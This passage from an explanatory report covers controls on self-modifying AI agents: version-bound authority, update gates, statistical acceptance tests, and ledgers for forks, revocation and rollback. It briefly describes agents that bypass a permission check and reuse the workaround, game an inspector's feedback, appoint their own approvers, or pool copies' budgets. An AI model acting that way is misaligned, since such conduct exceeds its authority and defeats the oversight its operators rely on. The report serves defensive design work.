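If *E_t* is all the evidence held at time *t* and *X_t* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, the evidence that counts is

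$$E_t^* = \{e \in E_t : \text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e,X_t)\}$$

In the paper's example, a trading agent learns from simulated trades and revises its own harness, which moves from version 17 to version 18. The evaluation of version 17 is still genuine and in date, and therefore valid, but it isn't applicable to the harness the agent now uses. Version 18 may well be better, but improvement alone doesn't give it any authority. If no other evidence shows that version 18 executes orders reliably, the policy might let the agent continue to analyse and simulate trades while a person approves each live order. A separate evaluation of version 18 could then let the agent place live orders without approval again.

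Policies can differ even when the evidence is the same. After an update, one trader might forbid all orders while another allows simulated trades. A firm could also accept in advance evidence that covers a class of updates, so that only changes outside that class would require a new evaluation.

An action may already be in a queue when the agent's authority changes. ACCA handles this by giving each state of the agent's authority a number, called an authority epoch. Suppose the system authorises an order under epoch 41 and places it in a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. The enforcement point rejects the order because it carries the number 41. The agent can ask again, but the order must then pass every check under epoch 42. A system that cancels permissions only when someone edits a policy could have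 let the old order through, because nobody edited a policy here.

The epoch advances whenever authority grows, shrinks or otherwise changes. A learning step that leaves permissions unchanged doesn't advance the epoch, so queued orders remain usable. Once an outside broker has irrevocably accepted an order, advancing the epoch can't recall it.

### Four changes, three answers

The approaches give different results when the accounts assistant or its supplier makes a change.

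| Change | Exact version | Governable individual | ACCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new script uses only permitted tools | Suspends the grant | Admits and logs the script | Keeps whatever authority the evidence still supports |
| The assistant becomes much more persuasive, with the same email access | Suspends the grant | Allows the emails | Narrows the authority only if the evidence rules cover persuasion |
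| A note turns a local exception into a general rule | Suspends the grant if the hash covers notes | Allows it unless an action breaks the contract | Narrows the authority if a claim depends on the notes |
| A supplier replaces the model behind an unchanged name | Misses it without access to the weights | Requires a signature, if the firm finds out | Narrows the authority, if the firm finds out and policy requires it |

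Suppose the new script sorts invoices by due date. The governable individual handles this well, because the assistant improves without taking up anyone's time. But permitted effects can still be mistakes. If the script sometimes pays an invoice twice, every payment may be within the contract. A colleague who had been asked to renew the grant might have read the script and found the bug.

Persuasion is a harder case. The assistant might be allowed to email suppliers about payment dates and, after an update, become very good at talking small suppliers into waiting six months for their money. The permitted effect is still sending an email to a supplier. Qin and colleagues intend competence to grow without limit inside the contract, so nothing in their scheme is triggered by the change. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under stated assumptions, no change to the agent can produce effects beyond the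 ceiling, but emails are within the ceiling however persuasive they are.

The firm could write a narrower contract that forbids the assistant from proposing new payment terms. A program would then have to judge the meaning of every email, which is much harder than checking an amount. The firm could instead set the ceiling for the most persuasive assistant it can imagine, but that might rule out ordinary correspondence.

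Tying authority to an exact version at least forces a review, but the reviewer would have to think of testing persuasion. ACCA could make email access depend on such a test, but only if whoever wrote the rules had foreseen the danger. The most serious objection to fixed boundaries is therefore that a system can become dangerous just by becoming more competent, and neither alternative fully removes that danger.

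Qin and colleagues use a robot example to discuss the third change. "The glass shelf flexes, grip lower" is a harmless local correction, but "Override grip limits when uncertain" would be a general rule that undermines a safeguard. If the grip limit is in the contract, the gate blocks the unsafe movement whatever the robot has concluded.

The accounts assistant might start with a note that one supplier's invoices need no matching order and end up with a note that regular suppliers' invoices don't need one either. If the payment service checks for a matching order, the second note changes nothing. But if the check is only the assistant's habit, the note removes the safeguard and the contract doesn't detect the loss. ACCA would detect it only if its records showed that the claim "the assistant checks orders" depended on the notes, or if a monitor detected a rise in unmatched payments. So a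 firm that uses a fixed contract should first list which of the assistant's habits it relies on and make the enforcement point check the important ones.

All three approaches have trouble when a supplier changes a model but keeps its name. The firm can't hash weights it doesn't hold, and it can't enforce the rule that a new supplier model requires a signature if nobody reports the change. Qin and colleagues know of no documented case in robotics, but providers do retire and replace the models they host. A contractual duty to announce replacements would help more than any of the three approaches. Behavioural tests can add a check, although the models in Qin and colleagues' experiment gave identical answers.

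Once the firm knows the model has been replaced, ACCA gives the most detailed response. Evidence about the old model no longer applies, and the firm might still let the assistant read invoices but withdraw its permission to pay them.

### Changes that nobody notices

ACCA keeps a map of which evidence depends on which parts of the agent and its surroundings. If the map leaves out the assistant's notes, a dangerous note doesn't affect the calculation, and the assistant keeps its full authority. The paper leaves detecting unknown changes and gaps in the map to future research.

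An exact-version rule has the opposite default, because an unexpected change to anything inside the hash stops the assistant. ACCA could do the same by suspending authority whenever a change doesn't match an entry in the map. That would be safer, but the firm would face many of the same interruptions until the map was fairly complete. The choice depends on whether a wrongful suspension or a missed change would do more harm. The strict default suits the assistant's payments, because the firm can usually just apologise for a late one, but suspending an agent that keeps a hospital's power running may be dangerous.

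### When renewing a grant becomes routine

Firms usually deploy a learning agent because it improves without anyone rebuilding it. They lose much of that benefit if the director has to renew the agent's authority each time it learns something. An agent on Cursor's five-hour update cycle would need about 34 new grants a week. The experiments on human approval suggest that people who approve requests frequently tend to stop reading them, so the director could end up signing every new version with little judgement.

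Qin and colleagues see the same danger in their own proposal, since signing becomes a formality when people must do it too often. They suggest a lighter signature for routine widening within limits the operator has already approved, and a fuller one for anything new. This would reduce the work, but someone would still have to decide what counts as routine.

Frequent small decisions also make it hard to see how far an agent has changed. Tallam argues that the main risk is that many reasonable updates may add up to a change that nobody authorised. Suppose each weekly adapter changes how the assistant handles 1.2 per cent of invoices. If every week affects different invoices, the assistant will treat 62 per cent of them differently after a year, although no comparison between consecutive versions will have shown more than 1.2 per cent. When the firm renews the grant, it therefore needs to compare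 the current version with the one it originally trusted, as well as with the previous one.

The approaches can work together, because different layers need different treatment. The firm could tie the payment permission to an exact adapter, since the adapter changes once a week and nobody can read it. A contract could let the assistant add notes and scripts freely while the payment service enforces the limits and checks for a matching order. Evidence rules could cover outside conditions, for example by requiring approval of every payment during a wave of invoice fraud. The firm would need to make one deliberate decision a week, but someone would still have to foresee the problem of the persuasive emails.

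### How little is tested

ACCA has a prototype, which its author tested in controlled scenarios with one set of trading rules. The tests covered replacing a model, losing and recovering authority, and rejecting out-of-date orders before they reached a simulated broker. They did not cover an agent that learns online, uses outside trading, or a real broker, where an order can be in transit when authority changes.

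Qin and colleagues built AEROS, a research system for the governable individual that implements the stages of an agent's life, from learning skills to moving between bodies. The gate that stopped all 32 of their attacks is part of a separate test set-up. They know of no demonstration that follows one agent through its whole life. They propose comparing equally competent agents with and without the scheme to find out whether its guarantees outweigh its drawbacks.

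Even agents that don't learn often lack the controls that these proposals build on. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let the person contest it afterwards.

Zhang and Zhang report no measurements but describe a study that would help to choose between the approaches. Researchers would give agents the same tasks before and after controlled changes. They would count how often an old grant survived, a changed agent acted outside its original permissions, a harmless change suspended the grant and users had to reauthorise the agent. Without such figures, a firm can't tell whether an exact-version rule would interrupt its assistant once a week or ten times a day, or how many of those interruptions would prevent harm.

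## Deciding whether an update may take effect

If the firm ties the accounts assistant's payment permission to one exact adapter, someone has to decide every week whether the next adapter may replace it. A full update gate has seven steps.

| Step | At the firm | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | The vendor delivers an adapter, describes its training data and states which version it replaces | A change nobody can trace |
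| Quarantine | The installer keeps the file where the live assistant can't load it | Effects before anyone has decided |
| Testing | A tester runs the old and new adapters on the same invoices | A change that makes the assistant worse |
| Authorisation | The finance director decides whether to install it | A change by someone with no right to make it |
| Scope | Her approval names the tasks and the period it covers | A lesson from one task spreading to others |
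| Gradual release | The new adapter handles a small share of invoices first | A fault that reaches every supplier on the same day |
| Monitoring | The firm compares results with a recorded baseline and can restore the old adapter | Harm that appears later |

Quarantine matters because other changes may soon build on a bad one. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) describes an agent that learned a faulty skill for handling conflicting edits in Git, a version-control program. One round later, the agent had derived two more skills from it. Removing the original left both in place, and they still failed four of seven related test tasks.

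Gradual release limits the damage from a fault but can easily miss a rare one. If a new adapter misreads one invoice in 200, the chance that the first 100 invoices include at least one error is only 39 per cent. The chance reaches 95 per cent after about 600 invoices, and someone still has to notice the error.

### Evidence and permission

Permission for an update has to come from someone entitled to give it, and a good test result is not permission. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that bypasses a permission check to finish a task. The workaround earns a high score, so the agent saves it as a skill and reuses it. The test was right that the agent had finished the task, but nobody had allowed it to bypass the check.

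Chen and colleagues therefore use two separate inputs for each update, a score for how useful it seems and a condition that represents the safety and authorisation evidence. The usefulness score may cover less than it appears to because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a passing test is evidence only about the piece of work it checked. To show that the agent has improved, researchers must compare it with an unchanged copy on later tasks that played no part in the update.

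An update can also fail its test and still be authorised. If the old adapter can't read a new tax form at all, the director might install a new one that narrowly failed its test. She has the authority to accept that risk, and she can estimate its size from the test result.

### Keeping the proposer away from the test

A vendor that ran its own tests could choose easy invoices, stop testing as soon as the new adapter was ahead, or leave failed attempts out of the report. A program that proposes updates may do the same, even without intent to deceive, if its developers reward it for getting updates accepted.

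*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) doesn't let a proposed change alter four things: the program that scores it, the test data, the code that decides whether it passes, and the record of earlier attempts. Changing any of these needs its own justification, because a result obtained under the old rules can't authorise new ones.

*HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses one agent to propose changes to a harness and a separate agent to inspect them. The inspector checks each update for leaked test data and for too many worked examples in the prompt, and only updates that pass go on to a performance test. If the inspector rejects an update, it gives its reasons, and the proposer may revise the update up to a fixed number of times. The limit on revisions is important because the reasons help the proposer fix real problems but also show it how to satisfy the inspector without fixing them.

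Two agents that run on the same model may still share its blind spots. Gong and colleagues warn that these blind spots can get worse if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it previously selected. At the firm, an outside tester could hold the test invoices while the director still decides whether the vendor's update takes effect. Neither should depend on the update being approved.

### Losses hidden in an average

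Many gates accept any update that raises the average score, even if it breaks cases that used to work. For example, a new adapter might correctly read 30 test invoices that the old one misread, but misread 25 that the old one got right. These gates would accept it because its average score is higher.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare the old and new versions item by item to expose these regressions, or cases that the update breaks. If *w* is the number of wins, *ℓ* the number of regressions and *n* the number of items the old version solved, their gate accepts an edit to a skill only when

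$$w - \lambda\ell > 0, \qquad p(w,\ell) < \alpha, \qquad \frac{\ell}{n} \le \tau$$

The number *λ* is at least 1 and sets how many wins it takes to make up for a regression. The second condition requires that luck alone would rarely produce such a good record, and the third caps the share of solved items that an edit may break. With *λ* equal to 1, a worthless edit has a 0.4 per cent chance of eight wins in eight decided cases, but a 36 per cent chance of at least five. At the usual 5 per cent level, the gate would accept eight wins and no losses, but not five wins and three losses.

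Wang and colleagues tested the gate with four models on five sets of tasks. It reduced regressions in 19 of the 20 combinations compared with a gate that looked only at the average, and matched that gate in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of office questions, the regression rate fell from 42.8 per cent to zero. The gate also achieved a higher final score than the average-only gate in all 20 combinations, so it was still letting useful edits through rather than avoiding regressions by refusing every edit.

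### The error in repeated tests

A 5 per cent error rate applies to one test. If the vendor submits 20 worthless adapters and the firm tests each independently, the chance of accepting at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

After 52 weekly tests it would be 93 per cent. The same problem arises if the vendor resubmits one adapter until it passes, or if the tester checks the score after every invoice and stops when the score is favourable.

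Choosing the best of several candidates adds another bias, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that when an agent proposed more candidate updates, the best of them improved, but the gap between it and the one the acceptance rule chose also grew. Generating more candidates therefore helps less than it seems unless the test also improves.

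Wu and colleagues measured the effect of repeated testing in a simulation where they knew the value of every change. A program repeatedly adjusted how it calculated areas under curves and kept any setting that did better on eight sampled problems. In 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, it accepted at least one change that brought no improvement, a figure that includes harmless changes with no effect.

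The firm can fix this by spreading one error budget across all its tests. For 20 tests, it could allow each an error rate of 0.25 per cent, which keeps the total at or below 5 per cent. If it doesn't know how many tests there will be, it can give attempt *k* the rate

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

The first attempt gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 and the third 0.42. The rates never add up to more than 5 per cent, however long the series runs. The limit holds even if the attempts influence one another, provided each test is valid given everything that happened before it. Wu and colleagues reserve each attempt's share before revealing any results, and failed or interrupted attempts also use up their share.

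### Evidence that accumulates

An anytime-valid test lets the tester check the results after every case and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without raising the error rate, whereas an ordinary statistical test fixes the number of cases in advance. One way to build an anytime-valid test is as a series of bets on the new adapter.

The tester draws an invoice and runs both adapters on it. The result *X* is +1 if only the new one is right, −1 if only the old one is right and 0 if they do equally well. The accumulated evidence after *n* invoices is

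$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + \lambda X_i), \qquad \text{accept when } E_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The evidence starts at 1, and *λ* here is the fraction of it that the tester bets on each invoice. If the new adapter is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair, so the evidence does not grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped at 20 would come out ahead on average, which is impossible when the bets are at best fair. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

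With *λ* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Each win multiplies the evidence by 1.5, each loss halves it, and each tie leaves it unchanged.

| Results so far | Evidence | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 wins, no losses | 17.1 | Continue |
| 7 wins, 1 loss | 8.5 | Continue |
| 9 wins, 1 loss | 19.2 | Continue |
| 10 wins, 1 loss | 28.8 | Accept |

With no losses, the new adapter would have passed after eight wins. Five wins could have been enough if the results were checked only once, after a number of decided cases fixed in advance, because a worthless adapter wins five in a row only 3.1 per cent of the time. The test requires more wins because it allows the results to be checked at any time.

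Most invoices are ties, so even a good adapter needs a large sample. If an adapter corrects three invoices in every 100 and spoils one, the evidence takes roughly 570 invoices to reach 20. Under the shared error budget, the first such adapter needs about 700 invoices and the fifty-second about 2,100, because the threshold rises with each adapter. The firm could start a new budget each year, but its 5 per cent guarantee would then cover each year separately.

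The guarantee also requires the tester to draw the test invoices after the vendor has finalised the adapter, and those invoices must resemble the ones the assistant will receive. If the tester draws at random from a fixed collection of past invoices, the result supports a claim about that collection, but not necessarily about next month's invoices.

### An agent with statistical certificates

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds tests of this kind into a coding agent called SEA. The base model stays fixed, but the agent can change its harness and a small "steering adapter". In the experiments, the adapter held only the probabilities of choosing among written strategies, such as "localize and edit early", so no model weights changed.

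One of SEA's gates runs the old and new harness on the same tasks. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts a penalty for how far the edit shifts the rewards. The gate accepts the edit if the result is at least −0.02, so it tolerates a small loss. The lower estimate stays valid however often the program checks it, and each comparison uses part of a total error budget of 5 per cent.

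Another gate tests whether the scores that SEA uses to rank its strategies have drifted too far from a fixed reference. It rejects an update when the accumulated evidence of excessive drift reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the test's share of the error budget. This gate accepts an update unless there is strong evidence against it, whereas a new harness is accepted only with evidence that it is not much worse. When there are few observations, this gate can therefore let through a harmful change that the harness rule would block.

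Every decision produces a certificate that records the algorithm, the round, the decision, the error budget used so far, the measurements and a note. An auditor could use it to reconstruct why SEA accepted an edit. At most, it supports a statistical claim about one change on one measure. The listed fields include no approver and no digital signature, so the certificate doesn't show that anyone with authority allowed the change. Sengupta also doesn't prove that the guarantees hold when the agent generates its own data and several gates work together.

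Sengupta tested SEA on 52 real software bugs, all but one from the Django and Matplotlib projects. The controls used the same surrounding software with all the algorithms under test turned off.

| Base model | Control | Full set of algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.2 | 24 solved | 28 solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 solved | 34 solved |

These results provide little evidence about the gates. Sengupta turned the harness gate off in the full system because each round took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for all the other scheduled parts together. When he ran that gate alone with GPT-5.5, it accepted no edits, so the agent was in effect the same as the control. The agent still solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 in the control run. Since these two runs differed by seven tasks, gains of four and five could be due to chance.

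Judging by the logs, any real gain seems to have come mostly from extra debugging. SEA writes its own tests from the bug report, keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired program, and uses them to guide its search for a fix. Separate tests, which SEA never sees, measure the final repair once. A proposer can therefore write useful tests for its own work, provided someone else's tests determine the result.

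### Gates for memory, skills and weights

| Layer | What a gate can examine before use | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | The note's wording, its source and any conflict with existing rules | Which future tasks will retrieve it |
| Skills | The code, and how tasks turn out with and without the skill | Cases in which the skill didn't run, or conflicts with other skills |
| Weights | Behaviour on sampled tasks | Changes on any task outside the sample |

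A system can delay an agent's memory updates until feedback arrives. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this with a customer-service agent for a simulated bank. The agent could search about 700 policy documents and attempted each of 97 tasks four times. If it tried to save a memory during a conversation, the system acknowledged the request but didn't store anything. The agent could write a lesson only after the conversation had ended and feedback had arrived.

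Some agents learned only whether they had succeeded. After a failure, they could record what to avoid but not claim to know the right answer. Other agents also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure and turned it into a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The table gives the average success rate.

| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
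| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The improvement appeared between attempts, as expected if memory caused it. With corrections, Mistral solved nine tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. The agent that received only verdicts learned fewer lessons but applied them more consistently. After a success, it succeeded on the next attempt 88 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the agent that received corrections.

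The experiment shows that an agent can learn under a delayed-write rule, but it doesn't measure how much harm the delay prevented, because no agent could write memories immediately for comparison. The feedback was always correct, the same tasks repeated, and each condition ran only once. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

Ordinary feedback can take much longer to arrive. A payment on a forged invoice looks successful until the real supplier complains, perhaps six weeks later. If the accounts assistant could save a lesson as soon as the payment went through, it might learn that the supplier's invoices need no matching order. Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off between adopting an update early, on fresh but incomplete evidence, and waiting, which delays any benefit. The firm could save notes about invoice layouts the same day but hold any note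 that relaxes a check until the supplier's monthly statement confirms the payments.

A memory gate's decisions may also affect other agents that read the same memories. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4 to 28.9 per cent when it read the memories that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up. Useful rules can transfer between models, and harmful ones might too.

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* found that the most valuable check on skills was replaying tasks the agent had not learned from. Removing this check reduced the success rate by 10 percentage points. Removing a later check on how the skills that passed worked together reduced it by 8 points, so testing each skill alone was not enough.

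Weights offer less to inspect, and there is less evidence that gates work for them. Wu and colleagues ran a short demonstration with an image classifier, in which their gate accepted one new set of weights and then rejected another trained from it. Two attempts show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to establish its error rate. A certificate for one set of weights doesn't cover the training method that produced it, so the firm can't approve the vendor's method once and assume that every later adapter is good.

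### Small losses that add up

Suppose the first adapter stops 900 of 1,000 forged test invoices and each new one stops 1 per cent fewer than its predecessor. The first update loses nine, a difference about as large as the chance variation in a test of that size. After 50 such updates the share of the original score that remains is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

The assistant would then stop only about 545 forgeries, even though each version had looked acceptable when compared with the previous one. SEA's harness gate is open to the same problem because it compares each edited version only with the one before it and tolerates a loss of 0.02. In principle, 50 edits that each lost 0.02 could lower the score from 1 to 0.

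*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline bio-creep. In its simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under approval policies that set no limit on errors across a series of updates. Two policies with such limits kept it under control and still approved most of the useful changes.

The firm can stop the decline by comparing every update with a fixed reference, the version it originally trusted. If it requires at least 95 per cent of the first adapter's safety score, the fifth update in the example just passes and the sixth fails. Wu and colleagues' stricter rule, under which each update must improve on the last, would also prevent a decline in the score it measures. But an update that helps the assistant read handwriting may have no effect on how well it detects forgeries, and would be blocked if the rule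 applied to both abilities. The firm could instead require each update to improve on last week's adapter in reading and to meet a minimum fraud-detection score based on the first adapter's. Gong and colleagues also recommend measuring capability and safety separately, because one can rise while the other falls.

The firm also needs to keep the reference up to date. Fraudsters change their methods, so an assistant that still stops every forgery from last year may miss this year's. The firm should keep the original adapter as well as its score. It can then run the original and current versions on new forgeries to tell whether the assistant has got worse or the forgeries are harder to detect.

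### What the gate does not measure

The gates described here can reject only the harm that their tests reveal. *Cortex* (2026) tested a gate for a coding agent on 29 candidate skills and rules with known effects. The tests missed the harm from the two harmful skills because the agent never opened them. They also missed the harm from the three harmful rules, which loaded only on tasks the agent was already failing and so couldn't make the results worse. The gate didn't accept two of the four candidates known to be useful, because the agent didn't open those either.

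Testers can design tests around possible damage. They can include tasks that the old version solves and confirm that the agent actually uses the new skill on them. This would correct the fault in *Cortex*, but someone still has to think of each kind of damage. For example, an adapter that made the assistant too persuasive with small suppliers would pass every test of reading invoices.

More tests also mean more wrongful rejections. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a run that recorded one gate's decisions without enforcing them. The gate would have rejected two of three memory updates for lowering the score by 10.4 and 6.2 points. On separate tasks, however, all three versions scored between 14.5 and 18.0 points above the original memory, so the measured drops were apparently noise. The run covered one memory system over a few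 rounds, and the updates had already passed another check, so the result doesn't show that gates are unnecessary.

Limits outside the model, such as those set by the payment service, are a stronger safeguard because they don't depend on predicting what an update will do. The firm has to rely on monitoring to catch harm done within those limits, and it should monitor outcomes that the update tests did not cover. With the persuasive adapter, it could track how long small suppliers wait to be paid and investigate if the average rises after an update.

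## Copies, successors and rollback

Suppose the vendor offers two new adapters, one trained on domestic invoices and one on foreign invoices. Both pass the update gate, so the firm replaces its accounts assistant with two versions. Because the firm ties payment permission to an exact adapter, each version gets its own permission, with a limit of €2,000 a day. Together they can pay out €4,000 a day, which the finance director never agreed to.

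Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the general form of the problem. A system that may spend 100 units produces two successors. Each stays within the original's permissions, so a rule that examines one successor at a time accepts both, and the pair can spend 200 units. The fixed ceiling that Zhang and Zhang propose does not prevent this by itself, because it is a set of permitted effects. Two copies of a set *E* make the same set, but two budgets add up:

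$$E \cup E = E, \qquad 100 + 100 = 200$$

One shared total in the payment service would keep the firm's two assistants within €2,000. Many agent systems lack a shared total. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents since 2023 in which agents overran a budget, though it does not estimate how common such incidents are. A shared total would not prevent the other failures that Zhu and Wang describe.

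| Failure | How it could happen at the firm |
| --- | --- |
| Permissions that are harmless apart | One version may read suppliers' bank details and the other may email outsiders, so together they can leak the details |
| A revoked ancestor | The director revokes an adapter while a copy descended from it is offline, and the copy later returns with a permission that still looks valid |
| Old and new versions active at once | The installer starts the new version and crashes before it has disabled the old one |
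| Spent authority that returns | The firm restores this morning's version, along with a record that none of today's limit has gone |
| Approvers under the candidate's control | The assistant starts two review agents, and both approve its next version |

### Identity and remaining authority

Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps a ledger outside the agents, and an enforcement point consults it before every protected action. The ledger identifies a version by more than its content. In simplified form, the identity of version *g* is

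$$\mathrm{id}(g) = H(r,\; n_g,\; \mathrm{parent}(g),\; A_g,\; m_g)$$

where *H* is a hash function, *r* the original grant, *n_g* a serial number that the ledger never reuses, *A_g* a set of markers for the grant, the version and all its ancestors, and *m_g* the hash of its content. If the firm installs the same adapter in March and again in June, *m_g* is the same but *n_g* differs, so the ledger counts two versions.

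In the prototype, the content hash covers eight items, including the code, the choice of model, the skills and the memory policy. It does not cover the memories themselves, so a new note would not change the identity unless the firm added the notes to the hashed items.

The ledger also tracks what each version may still spend. Across all versions under one grant, it enforces

$$\text{spent so far} + \sum_{\text{active } g} \text{remaining}_g \;\le\; \text{original grant}$$

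Suppose the assistant has spent €700 of a €2,000 grant when the firm splits the assistant in two, an operation called a fork. The ledger would accept shares of €800 and €500, which add up to the remaining €1,300, but would reject €800 and €600. The ledger disables the original in the same step, so the two new versions share its remaining authority. The budget covers the whole life of the grant, so a daily limit would need an addition to the protocol.

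Permissions without an amount need a different rule. The prototype lets only one active version hold each permission, so to have two versions paying suppliers, the firm would have to split "pay suppliers" into "pay domestic suppliers" and "pay foreign suppliers". The theory also allows several active versions to hold the same permission if the ledger counts them.

The ledger describes each action as a whole, such as "email bank details to an outsider", and a single version must hold permission for all of it. This stops versions from combining their separate permissions to carry out the action, but only if the enforcement point can detect bank details in an email.

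### Replacement and revocation

When one version replaces another, the ledger first reserves the old version's remaining authority for its successor. While the reservation lasts, the old version can't make new payments. The ledger then disables the old version and activates the new one in a single transaction, so no payment can occur between the two steps.

Activation also requires evidence from someone who doesn't answer to whoever proposed the new version. A registry outside the agents records who controls each approver, so the two review agents that the assistant started would count as the assistant. But the registry contains only declared relationships, so if the vendor secretly owned the outside tester, the tester would still count as independent.

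To revoke a version, the director has the ledger add its marker to a permanent list. The enforcement point then refuses any version whose ancestry includes a listed marker:

$$\text{allow only if } A_g \cap \text{Revoked} = \varnothing$$

The offline copy doesn't need to receive a message, because its next payment will fail. This doesn't work for tokens that services can check without contacting a central server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revoking them a largely unsolved problem, because there is no clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of agents that have delegated to one another.

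Each version in Zhu and Wang's method takes its authority from exactly one parent, so revoking the March adapter stops every version descended from it, including good ones. A good descendant can return only under a fresh grant from an independent source. The ledger accepts that grant only when no other version in the group is active. *VERA* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, instead revokes a single link and keeps any agent that still has another valid source of authority.

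The ledger traces the source of authority, which may differ from the source of the content. If a separate assistant with its own grant copied a faulty script from a revoked version, the ledger would still allow that assistant to operate.

### Restoring an earlier version

Zhu and Wang treat a rollback as the creation of a new version with old content. This version needs a new serial number and new approval, and its budget can't exceed what the current version has left. If the assistant has spent €1,900 of its €2,000, the restored version starts with at most €100.

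This rule complicates rollback in an emergency. Suppose a new adapter begins to pay forged invoices. The director's best course under these rules is to restore last week's adapter without revoking the faulty one, since replacement already disables it. If she revoked the faulty version first, she would need a fresh grant, because a restored version inherits its authority from the current version and a revoked version has none. If she revoked it after the restoration, both versions would stop, because the faulty version would by then be an ancestor of the restored one. She would also need to get the approval quickly, or have arranged in advance how to obtain it.

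### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol prevents all six failures, given ten assumptions. In plain terms, these require that:

- every protected action passes through the enforcement point, which checks for revocation each time
- records are authentic and permanent, and name every version's parent
- descriptions of actions omit nothing that the rules depend on, and shared budgets add up correctly
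- the ledger completes each change entirely or not at all, and never transfers more than the old version has left
- approvers that count as independent really are
- a repeated request with the same identifier returns the original receipt and costs nothing more.

The ledger's code can satisfy some of these, such as the limit on transfers, but others depend on the firm. The guarantee doesn't cover payments that bypass the ledger, such as those the assistant makes with its own key to the bank's website.

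### How the protocol was tested

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases, 14 that the ledger should allow and 18 that it should deny. Twenty-four of them change one part of an agent, such as its code or memory policy. Each change is harmless, reduces the agent's permissions, expands them or weakens a control. The other eight cases cover replacement, forks, revocation, rollback, approval and fresh grants.

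The researchers ran every case twice, once with direct commands and once with commands sent as messages. All 64 decisions were as expected. Both routes led to the same ledger, so the second run tested the translation of commands more than the rules. A separately written checker accepted all 64 records and rejected 28 altered ones, in which the researchers had changed an important fact and recalculated the hashes to make the record look intact. In another test, they interrupted a replacement at 16 points. The ledger recovered with exactly one version active each time, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in four.

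They also compared the protocol with simplified versions of other approaches.

| Approach | Cases decided as expected |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the permission while the session lasts | 14 of 32 |
| Require a new grant after any change | 18 of 32 |
| Revoke along chains of delegation | 23 of 32 |
| Check each version against a fixed ceiling | 29 of 32 |
| Full protocol | 32 of 32 |

Only six of the 32 cases were attacks involving copies, ancestry, handover or approval, and the ceiling missed three of them. Its overall score of 29 therefore overstates how well checking one version at a time works against such attacks. The protocol's perfect score is unsurprising, since its designers chose the cases. None of the listed cases directly tests permissions that become harmful when two copies combine them.

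Two further tests connected the ledger to public systems whose agents change their own code. The researchers created and restarted a real descendant in OurArk, which records an agent's code, prompts and tools together as a single version. They then used the editing tool of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which searches for better coding agents by modifying existing ones, to make one change that they had scripted. In both cases the ledger activated the successor and refused the predecessor's next action. The second test did not run the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolutionary search, so it shows that the ledger can be attached to such a system but not that it can handle hundreds of versions.

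The prototype doesn't authenticate its callers. It checks that an approval names an acceptable approver, but not that the approver sent it, which would take signatures or something similar. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which a key in secure hardware signs each request along with a counter. If the counter doesn't rise, the service revokes the key on the assumption that someone has cloned it. Zhu and Wang also leave out ledgers that run on several machines and versions with two parents, which an agent would produce by merging the improvements of two copies.

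### What rollback cannot undo

The ledger stops a restored version from regaining authority it had already used up, but it doesn't recover the money. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, separates three kinds of rollback: correcting what the agent has stored, unwinding a half-finished task and reversing an effect in the outside world. It calls rollback in general the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and it found reversing outside effects to be rarer still.

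Even restoring the agent's own state is unreliable. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, ran 347 tasks in each of five agent frameworks and returned each run to a saved point. In 67 per cent of the 1,735 runs, the restored agent lacked some of the state it had depended on or had the wrong version of it. In 68 per cent, it did something materially different the second time. The researchers counted any difference that could affect the task's outcome, so the figures measure potential harm, not actual harm.

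After a partial rollback, a system can also apply a sound judgement to the wrong version of what it judged. In the study's example, a coding agent removes malware from a project and records a clean scan. If a rollback restores the old files but keeps the scan result, the agent may release the infected project as safe.

Only 2.3 per cent of runs left behind an outside effect that the restored agent had forgotten, but most of the tasks involved no outside services. In a separate test of payments, messages and similar actions, the researchers interrupted the agent between acting and recording what it did. Recovery failed in more than nine out of ten cases, whichever step came first. An agent that pays before recording the payment may pay again after the interruption, while one that records the payment first may never make it.

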